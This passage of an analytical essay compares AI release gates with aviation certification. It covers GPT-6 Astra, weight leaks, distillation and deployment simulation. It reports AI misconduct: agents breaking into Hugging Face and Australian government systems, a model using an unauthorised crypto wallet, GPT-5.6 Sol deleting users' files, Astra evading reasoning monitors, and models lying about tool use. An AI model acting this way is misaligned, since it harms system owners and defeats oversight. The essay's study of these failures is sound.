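Outside checks have grown in 2026, but they still do not include the power to block a release. Anthropic must obtain an outside review when a Risk Report covers a model above its threshold for automated AI research and leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. The reviewers receive the report after the chief executive has approved it, so their comments may arrive too late to affect the decision. Anthropic and OpenAI have also let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo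 Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first four organisations to do so. They can inform the public and OpenAI's board but cannot block a release.

#### When a rival has weaker safeguards

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, say publicly that it is adjusting its requirements, and judge that doing so will not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

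There is a reasonable argument for the clause. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent less harm but still hinder legitimate users. However, a standard defined as better than a rival's falls whenever the rival's falls, and two labs with such clauses could justify several rounds of reductions. A second unprotected model also gives attackers another option if the first developer improves its safeguards. OpenAI did not rely on the clause in its announcements about GPT-6 Astra.

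Anthropic may also consider how it compares with its rivals. If that comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the Risk Report needs approval from Anthropic's board and from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. Anthropic has also committed to delaying development and release if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

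Aviation law has nothing equivalent. The FAA does not relax its limit on catastrophic failures because another country has certified a less safe aircraft, and it can keep that aircraft out of US service. A lab cannot keep its rivals' models off the market, which is the best argument for treating labs differently. Competition still affected the 737 MAX, which Boeing launched in 2011 in response to a new Airbus model.

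### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. A model has Critical capabilities if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets from a general instruction. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

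The framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it had not done so, and the framework's examples of safeguards were all for the High level. OpenAI therefore had to work out what would be good enough for Astra while Astra was on hold.

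OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The pause began after some of its other models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls, although a plain reading of the rule suggests a complete halt. OpenAI could reply that the rule stopped applying once it had specified the new controls. Also on August 18, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework, which *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described as no longer fitting the systems OpenAI was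 building.

On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer.

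OpenAI concluded in the same announcement that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. It had tested them against two dangers:

- Criminals might use Astra for attacks. On a set of prompts designed to get around its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Astra might attack a system on its own initiative. OpenAI gave it very hard security tasks, along with tempting chances to cheat by breaking into surrounding systems. Without its normal safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

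These are large improvements, but they fall far short of aviation's standard of evidence. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI also uses separate classifiers and account monitoring, which should stop many of the requests the model doesn't refuse. Whether these layers fail independently matters as much as it does for two parts of an aircraft, and a skilled attacker will look for a prompt that defeats them all. The perfect score for good behaviour is also limited evidence, because even 300 tests without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate in such tests is below about 1%.

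On September 3, OpenAI began releasing the model in phases under the name GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after the first warning. It restricted the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more people who defend computer systems.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published that day, acknowledges that one safeguard had weakened. OpenAI monitors the reasoning that its models write out before acting. Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include incriminating information. When researchers instructed it to evade the monitors, it sometimes completed sabotage tasks. OpenAI released Astra anyway because it broke security rules less often than Sol and because the evasion had mostly appeared when researchers asked for it. That may well have been the right decision, but OpenAI made it without a formal vote from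 any outside regulator, and its announcements do not name the person who approved the release.

Aviation also faces new technology that existing rules do not cover. The FAA then writes special conditions for the aircraft and normally publishes them for comment. The manufacturer may argue about them, but the FAA writes the final version.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's pause

Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

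This is better evidence of a working gate than the Astra release, because OpenAI gave up a planned launch when the labs were releasing models every few weeks. It also kept its promise, made after the GPT-4o update, to let such problems block a launch. However, alignment is not one of the three areas for which the framework sets High and Critical thresholds, and outsiders do not know what score would have been enough to allow the launch. In November OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI acknowledges that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

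On November 10, Anthropic reported in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). On November 9, it had judged, with uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

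Anthropic had been free to pause in any circumstances, but its policy requires a delay only in certain competitive situations. Anthropic clarified the threshold in April 2026 and revised it in July, conceding that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". By comparison, the FAA's main guidance on the probability of system failures stayed officially in force from 1988 to 2024.

### What the law adds

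California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model by the time of release. No state official has to read or approve the report before the model is released. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

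The duty to follow the framework turns a voluntary promise into a legal one. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI has also chosen to meet the law with a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) announced in May. It describes a top tier of cyber capability in almost the same words as the Critical threshold. It also commits OpenAI not to release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it leaves out the rule about halting development. Breaking that rule alone would therefore probably not violate the framework that California requires OpenAI to follow. Anthropic also handles its legal duties in documents separate from its policy.

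The European Union's AI Act goes further and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to the public. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories must decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and go ahead only if a model stays within it. They must also send a report on the model to the European Commission's AI Office, normally by the time of release, but they do not have to wait for an answer. The Commission can fine developers that break the rules, and if it later finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This power resembles the FAA's power to ground an aircraft more than its power to certify one, although a recall works only if the developer still controls the copies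 of the model.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and evaluators inside the labs, and would limit how fast AI may improve itself. He could gain from rules that bind rivals to what Anthropic already does, although the rules would bind Anthropic too.

### How far these are gates

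The frameworks have most of the parts of a phase gate. OpenAI specifies the evidence and the person who decides, and by default a model at the Critical level may not go forward. The delays to GPT-6 Astra and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra show that the process can stop a release when the company wants it to. Anthropic's Risk Reports are closer to a regular safety audit, since their timing depends on the calendar instead of the release schedule.

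Under AI safety frameworks, the organisation that wants to release the model also sets the standard, judges the evidence and can change the rules, so the gates are not like those in aircraft certification. NASA is a closer comparison because it also judges its own work, but it puts a review board and a separate chain of command between the project and the decision, and it answers to Congress for delays and costs. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is less independent than NASA's reviewers, since the chief executive appoints its members and can decide without them.

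Giving an outside authority the final decision would not be enough by itself. The FAA had that power over the 737 MAX and approved a fatal design because it relied on Boeing's rating of the danger and did not fully understand what had changed. An AI regulator would face the same difficulty, with products that change faster and less agreement about how to test them. It would need direct access to the models and staff who can run their own tests, and the embedded evaluators are an early form of both. Until an authority outside the labs can refuse a release, the gates will work only as long as the labs' leaders are willing to enforce them.

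## What cannot be taken back after a release

If a lab's review lets a dangerous model through, the lab can still withdraw it, and continuous delivery relies heavily on that option. Withdrawal stops people from using the model, but it does not undo the effects the model has already had. In the formula for expected loss, s × h × t + R, withdrawal ends the harm that grows with time, and R is the harm that remains afterwards. When OpenAI rolled back the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, the flattery stopped, but the rollback could not reverse decisions users had already made on the model's advice.

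### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty file 78 minutes after releasing it, but its customers spent more than a week repairing the damage. Those customers install a program called a sensor, which watches a computer for signs of attack. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike regularly sends the sensors small data files that describe new kinds of attack.

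CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a template for one type of file, which listed 21 fields when the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. In the tests and in the first four releases, the files accepted anything in the last field, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. The July file required a specific value there, so the sensor tried to read a 21st entry from a list of 20, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic check had passed the file because the check was designed for a sensor that supplied all 21 values.

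The withdrawal protected every machine that had not yet downloaded the file, but it did little for those that had already crashed. Because the sensor loads early when Windows starts, many machines crashed again at each restart before they could download a corrected file. Technicians had to start them in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), the company introduced automated repair on July 22, and about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by the evening of July 29. Recovery took about 200 times as long as the withdrawal.

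Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever*). But many of the affected devices belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks, so people who had never heard of CrowdStrike missed flights and medical appointments.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of the sensor itself in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters. It did not stage the data files, which it regarded as configuration rather than code. After the outage it added a canary test and a staged rollout for these files, through successively larger "deployment rings" with a waiting period in each. Customers can also choose when and where they receive the files.

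These steps would almost certainly have helped, because crashes are among the easiest failures to notice. If the first ring had held 0.1% of the affected machines, about 8,500 would have crashed, though technicians would still have had to repair many of them by hand. Under the new process, machines in the later rings wait longer for protection against new attacks. The outage is strong evidence against the premise that rollback restores the earlier state, but not against the premise that releasing to a small share first limits the harm, because CrowdStrike had not done that. For some harms from AI models, both premises are false.

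### Published and stolen weights

A lab that publishes a model's weights can take down its own copy, but not the copies that other people have downloaded. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people were sharing the files directly with each other, so there was no central server to shut down. The largest LLaMA model has 65 billion parameters, which take up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can copy that in about 17 minutes.

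Similarly, in January 2024 an employee of an early customer of the French company Mistral leaked a compressed version of an older Mistral model. The copy carried a watermark, which can help a company trace a leak but not reverse it. In both cases, a leak by one person with legitimate access made vetting everyone else pointless.

Whoever holds the weights can also remove most of the safeguards. A stolen copy comes without the lab's filters, which run on the lab's servers. The model's training to refuse dangerous requests is copied with the weights, but further training can undo it. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues undid it in a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities.

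The danger can also grow after publication. When someone finds a way around the safeguards of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI can change its filters the same day. It could not do that for a published model, and other people could give the model new tools and train it further. R may therefore still be rising years after the release.

Irreversible releases are not always harmful. When OpenAI published the full version of GPT-2, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Published weights also let outside researchers study a model closely and let users keep a version they like. But a lab has to decide correctly before it publishes weights, because it cannot take them back if it later finds a problem. Publication therefore suits a phase gate much better than a gradual rollout.

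### Rival models trained on a model's answers

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining the weights. In a method called distillation, the competitor sends the model many prompts, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The lab can close the competitor's accounts, but it cannot remove what the competitor's model has already learned.

In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University used 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model to train the smallest LLaMA model to follow instructions. The result, Alpaca, cost less than $600. The researchers took down their public demonstration soon afterwards, partly because Alpaca made things up, but the examples and the training code stayed online. People could therefore still train new models on the OpenAI model's answers after OpenAI retired it in January 2024.

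The amount of ability a rival gains this way varies. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), by Gudibande and colleagues, found that such copies picked up ChatGPT's style but closed little of the gap in ability on tasks that their training examples did not cover. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reported stronger results in 2025. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on answers from its R1 model scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, while a model of the same size that it trained directly by reinforcement learning scored 47%. But DeepSeek was copying its own model with full access, so an outsider might do less well.

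In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. On a service with 500 million users, 24,000 accounts would be about one in 20,000. A typical canary group, the small share of users who get a new model first, would be far larger, so a rival could collect a great deal from a model before its full release.

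### Disclosed secrets and discovered flaws

Information is hard to take back even when a lab reacts quickly. In March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It later found that the bug might also have revealed payment details, such as names, addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active in a nine-hour period. Taking the service down could not undo any earlier disclosures. A typical canary release reaches about the same percentage of users.

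Models can also find flaws in other people's software. Shutting down the model does not remove the flaws, and anyone who has read the model's answer still knows about them. The danger ends only when the software's developers write a fix and its users install it. Besides the two flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Astra found several in a well-protected operating system, which together let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. OpenAI was reporting the JavaScript flaws to the engine's developers when it announced the results, but a criminal who found them with the same model would have kept them secret.

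Even when researchers find a software flaw responsibly, the discovery can start a race between attackers and the people installing repairs. In October 2026, security researchers using AI found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. Word of the flaws leaked early, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government took several websites offline to repair them. SC Media UK had found no reports of mass attacks by October 26. The researchers probably did more good than harm, since the flaws already existed and someone malicious might have found them first. But after the leak, attackers knew where to look, and nobody could reverse that.

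### Agents in other people's systems

An agent can change systems whose owners never chose to use it. Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to obtain non-public data from a government health agency. It then broke into a website that another agency, Services Australia, runs to provide statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance.

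Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. The agent found a way to run commands on the site's server without a password. It read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files, retrieved some non-public data, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything.

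According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the breach happened during internal training and evaluation, not after a public release, and the agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. But customers also give agents access to the internet, and the effects of a breach by a customer's agent would be just as hard to undo.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. It told Services Australia on September 10, 83 days after the event, by writing to an e-mail address for tips from the public. Staff first noticed the message the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on September 15. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the government closed the website and moved the data to more secure systems. By then the information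 the agent had taken was already public. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later described the direct consequences as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

The breach is weak evidence of how much damage agents usually do, but it shows that the victim has to repair it. OpenAI could change its own practices, and *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation. Only the Australian government could close the website, secure the data and check the rest of its systems, and deleting the agent would have done none of this. If the server had held patients' records, making them public would not have solved the government's problem.

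Forlini describes another case from June 2026, in which an OpenAI model under test found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used the wallet to make a payment. OpenAI discovered this in September. A bank can often reverse a fraudulent card payment, but most cryptocurrency payments are final unless the recipient agrees to return the money.

A model already on sale has also reportedly caused lasting damage. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) summarises press reports in which several developers said that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files, and in some cases whole databases, without permission. Withdrawing the model would not have restored the data. The developers could recover it only if they had kept backups that the agent could not reach.

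### Users' attachment to a model

Withdrawing a version can also do harm. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT without a notice period (Willison, 2025). People who returned to a conversation with GPT-4o found themselves talking to GPT-5. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

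OpenAI reversed the decision within days, and by August 12 GPT-4o was available again to all paying users. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) quotes a post in which Sam Altman wrote that people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier technology. He called it a mistake to suddenly remove models that people relied on.

OpenAI could restore GPT-4o quickly because it still had the weights, so in one sense the rollback succeeded. But rollback is meant for cases where the new version is dangerous and the old one is safe, and these users objected to losing the old version. Restoring it also only postponed the loss. Altman had promised plenty of notice before any later removal. OpenAI announced the removal on January 29, 2026, and carried it out about two weeks later. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each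 day, but on a service with hundreds of millions of users, that is hundreds of thousands of people. Fortune (2026) described a small group of them begging Altman to keep the model, and the hosts of a podcast he appeared on received thousands of messages about it.

Those who protested were not a representative sample, so it is hard to know how many users suffered real distress, or whether their attachment was good for them. Customers also complain when a company changes ordinary software, but if people form relationships with a model, withdrawing it probably hurts them more the longer it has been in use. If a lab finds that a model is harming some of its users, those users may resist its withdrawal most strongly. Giving them notice would soften the loss but prolong the harm.

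### When one user is enough

The formula multiplies the harm by s. This works well when harm is spread evenly, as it mostly is in the online shop, but badly when one person can do most of the damage.

Suppose a service has 500 million users, and one in a million is willing and able to use its new model to build a computer worm, a program that spreads by itself. The worm would do $1 billion of damage. A second one would add almost nothing, because it would use the same flaws and reach the same machines. If the lab first releases the model to a randomly chosen fraction s of users, it can expect that group to include 500s attackers. The chance of at least one is about 1 − e^(−500s), and multiplying that by $1 billion gives the expected loss.

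| Share of users | Number of users | Expected attackers | Chance of at least one | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 500 million | 500 | almost 100% | $1 billion |
| 10% | 50 million | 50 | almost 100% | $1 billion |
| 1% | 5 million | 5 | 99.3% | $993 million |
| 0.1% | 500,000 | 0.5 | 39% | $393 million |
| 0.01% | 50,000 | 0.05 | 4.9% | $49 million |

Releasing the model to 1% of users instead of to everyone reduces the expected loss by less than 1%. To reduce it by 95%, the lab would have to start with only 50,000 people, a group small enough to vet instead of choosing at random.

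A fast rollback doesn't help much either. Suppose an ordinary fault in the same release would cost $1,000 a minute if everyone had the new version. At 1% of users, an hour of it costs 0.01 × $1,000 × 60, or $600, and detecting it in one minute instead of 60 saves $590. But almost all of the expected loss is in R, and the $993 million does not change if the attacker got what they needed in the first minute.

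The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and the result also depends on the assumption that a second worm does no further damage. If each of the 500 attackers could do a separate $1 billion of damage, a 1% release would reduce the expected loss proportionally, from $500 billion to $5 billion. The premise would then hold on average, but $5 billion would still be far too much to pay for a test.

An agent can cause a similar problem without any malicious user. Suppose customers give agents 10 million tasks a day, and in one task out of 10 million the agent damages a system that many organisations share, at a cost of $50 million. A 1% release that lasts a day covers 100,000 tasks and has a 1% chance of causing the accident, so the expected loss is $500,000. Limiting the release to 1% makes the accident a hundred times less likely, but an accident would still cost $50 million, and most of the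 victims may never have used the lab's product.

### What a lab can still control

A lab that runs a model only on its own servers has far more control than Meta had over LLaMA. It can withdraw the model from everyone, add filters, or restrict one account without affecting the others. OpenAI made Astra refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it considers higher risk, and gave its monitoring more context about those users' activity. Separate programs check an agent's reasoning and actions while it works and can stop a task that seems unauthorised. In ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, users may then review the action and decide whether the agent should continue, but for customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops.

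These controls work best with a small release. In the worm example, a filter that stopped 99% of attackers would still let five through after a full release, which leaves a 99.3% chance that at least one succeeds. A 1% release without the filter gives the same chance. With both, the expected number of successful attackers falls to 0.05 and the chance of at least one to 4.9%. This calculation assumes that attackers succeed or fail independently, so it would be too optimistic if the first one to get past the filter told the others how.

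Stopping an agent before it acts is more valuable than withdrawing it afterwards, because it can prevent irreversible losses. A pause before an agent deletes a database works like a small phase gate inside a service that otherwise runs continuously. However, OpenAI expects its checks to interrupt some legitimate work, including defensive security work and long-running tasks. If users have to approve too many harmless actions, they may start approving them without looking.

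A lab's controls work only on its own servers, so they don't affect rival models already trained on its model's answers or outside systems that an agent has already changed. Account limits also depend on knowing who is behind each account, which is difficult when a rival can open thousands under false names. All these controls depend on keeping the weights secure, because a stolen copy would run without account limits or monitoring and would keep working after the lab had shut down the original.

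## Failures that a gradual rollout does not show

A lab can restrict accounts, add filters or withdraw a model only after it learns that something is wrong. The case for light approval assumes that failures show up quickly in something the team measures. But a failure can go unnoticed if it is too rare to occur among the first users, if its effects come later, if no metric records it, or if the model behaves differently when it appears to be in a test.

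### Rare failures

A small release is unlikely to cause a rare accident, and for the same reason it is unlikely to reveal one. Suppose a model fails on each message with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n messages pass without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a lab has seen no failures, p could still be above zero, and the lab needs to know how far above. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would have produced at least one failure with a probability of more than 95%. The largest value left, called the 95% upper bound, satisfies:

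(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which gave the 1% bound for 300 clean tests of GPT-6 Astra.

Suppose a service handles ten million messages a day and sends 1% of them to a new version for one day. If none of those 100,000 messages produces a failure, the lab can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 33,000. A failure that happens once in ten million messages has about a 1% chance of appearing during this canary release, but would happen about once a day after the full release.

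| Messages without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of seeing a one-in-ten-million failure | Time to collect them at 1% of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 0.1% | 2.4 hours |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 1% | 1 day |
| 1 million | 1 in 330,000 | 10% | 10 days |
| 10 million | 1 in 3.3 million | 63% | 100 days |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 95% | 300 days |

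Even these figures are optimistic, because n should count only the messages that could have triggered the fault. If one message in 1,000 asks an agent to delete files, the canary includes about 100 such requests, and the upper bound on their failure rate is 3%. CrowdStrike's tests and first four releases did not reveal its fault because none of them could trigger it.

The rule also holds only if reviewers recognise every failure. If they miss half, the bound doubles to 6/n. Automated graders can check far more messages than people, but they raise false alarms. A grader that wrongly flags one message in 10,000 would raise 1,000 false alarms in a day of full traffic and catch perhaps one real failure.

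Labs can make rare failures more common in testing by choosing difficult inputs. Red-teamers, people who try to provoke a model into misbehaving, might find a kind of prompt on which it fails once in 1,000 tries. The lab then needs only about 3,000 tries with such prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the failure. But red-teamers mostly find the kinds of failure they look for, and the lab cannot infer from their results how often ordinary users will encounter a failure.

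### OpenAI's deployment simulation

In June 2026 OpenAI published *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a way to estimate those ordinary rates before release. Their method, deployment simulation, is a kind of shadow test that uses recorded conversations. Researchers take users' conversations with an earlier model and remove identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for known types of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new ones. After the release, the researchers apply the same graders to real conversations to check how accurate the forecasts were.

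The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 20 categories of misbehaviour it tracked, eleven concerned harmful content or the treatment of vulnerable users, and nine concerned conduct such as inventing facts or lying about tool use.

Williams and colleagues first tested whether the simulation could predict if a type of misbehaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's existing test, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Both methods covered nine categories of disallowed content, which gave 27 comparisons across three changes of model. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and the older test in seven. Over all 27, the simulation was correct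 in 20 and the older test in 16.

The simulation predicted large changes better than the older test, but this result rests on few cases. Three of the older test's six misses were for extremist content. None of the models had given extremist replies to its prompts, so the test could not predict whether such replies would become more or less common. The simulation did better on extremist content because it used a much wider range of conversations, though extremist replies were also very rare in real use.

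For GPT-5.4, the researchers also compared the simulation with a simpler forecast that every rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but there was no statistically significant gain overall (p = 0.66). One reason is that many rates barely changed. The simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is useful, but a lab learns which rates have changed that much only after the release.

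| Misbehaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its simulation predicted almost exactly a tripling in the rate of lying about tools. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this would almost disappear, but it tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low. Across all the models, the median error was a factor of 1.5.

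To find out what caused the large errors, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and live services, and had little to do with changes in what users asked. Engineers can probably fix much of this mismatch. With a perfect copy of the live service, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

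Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, before anyone on the team had looked at the real results. The revised forecasts were therefore a fair test of the method, but they did not exist when OpenAI decided to release the model.

The audit for new types of misbehaviour found one, calculator hacking. This behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers detected it when they later ran the audit on a simulation of that release. They knew of no other significant new misalignment in the ChatGPT conversations from these deployments, so the audit's ability to find other types is largely untested.

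#### What the simulation cannot detect

In OpenAI's experiments, the simulation could not measure behaviour occurring in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The rule of three gives a similar limit, about 1 in 233,000, for the 700,000 conversations in the GPT-5.4 sample. For new types of misbehaviour the limit is higher, about 1 in 35,000, because the researchers assumed the audit would reliably notice a new type only if it appeared at least ten times. OpenAI acknowledges that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million, and still relies on red-teaming for such cases.

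Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots. An agent's next step may depend on files and websites that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm researchers are trying to predict. The main study left out coding agents and customers who connect their own software to the models.

For a separate test on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, the researchers had another model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from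 guessing.

That is a good result for familiar tools, but old tasks may not draw out a new model's new abilities. Williams and colleagues warn against relying on their results after a sudden jump in what models can do. GPT-6 Astra was such a jump, at least in cybersecurity. OpenAI simulated it on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests Astra is safer than Sol at the work OpenAI's staff already gave to models, but it is weaker evidence about work that only Astra can do.

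Outside evaluators can try the method with public data, but the results are less accurate. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with recent private data.

### Delayed failures

Some harms take longer to appear than the canary lasts. Suppose a lab gives a new model to 1% of users for a week and then to everyone, and the model causes a harm that appears after 30 days of use. The first cases appear on day 30, when the other 99% of users have already had the model for 23 days. To learn of the harm before the full release, the lab would have to run the canary for at least 30 days. That is longer than Anthropic's recent average gap between models, so a newer model might arrive before the canary finished.

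Code written by a model can contain a security flaw that does no damage until an attacker finds it months later. Users may also become dependent on a chatbot over many conversations that each look harmless. OpenAI's simulation can flag a reply that encourages dependence, but it generates only one reply per conversation and cannot measure what happens to a user over several months. Simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the researchers' forecasts, but they were forecasting how often the model gives bad replies, which may not reflect the long-term effects of those replies.

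A failure can also happen immediately and go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be offline. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of transcripts from other tests that also had internet access. The company came across those transcripts in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth case, from January 2026. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and examined 9.2 million of them more closely, but found nothing else as serious.

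The January case had therefore been in Anthropic's records for about seven months. These were tests, not public releases, but a company could overlook an agent's intrusion into a customer's systems in the same way. Detailed records help because the lab can search them again once it knows what to look for. However, the search can only limit further harm, and the lab may have released several newer models by then.

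### Failures that no metric records

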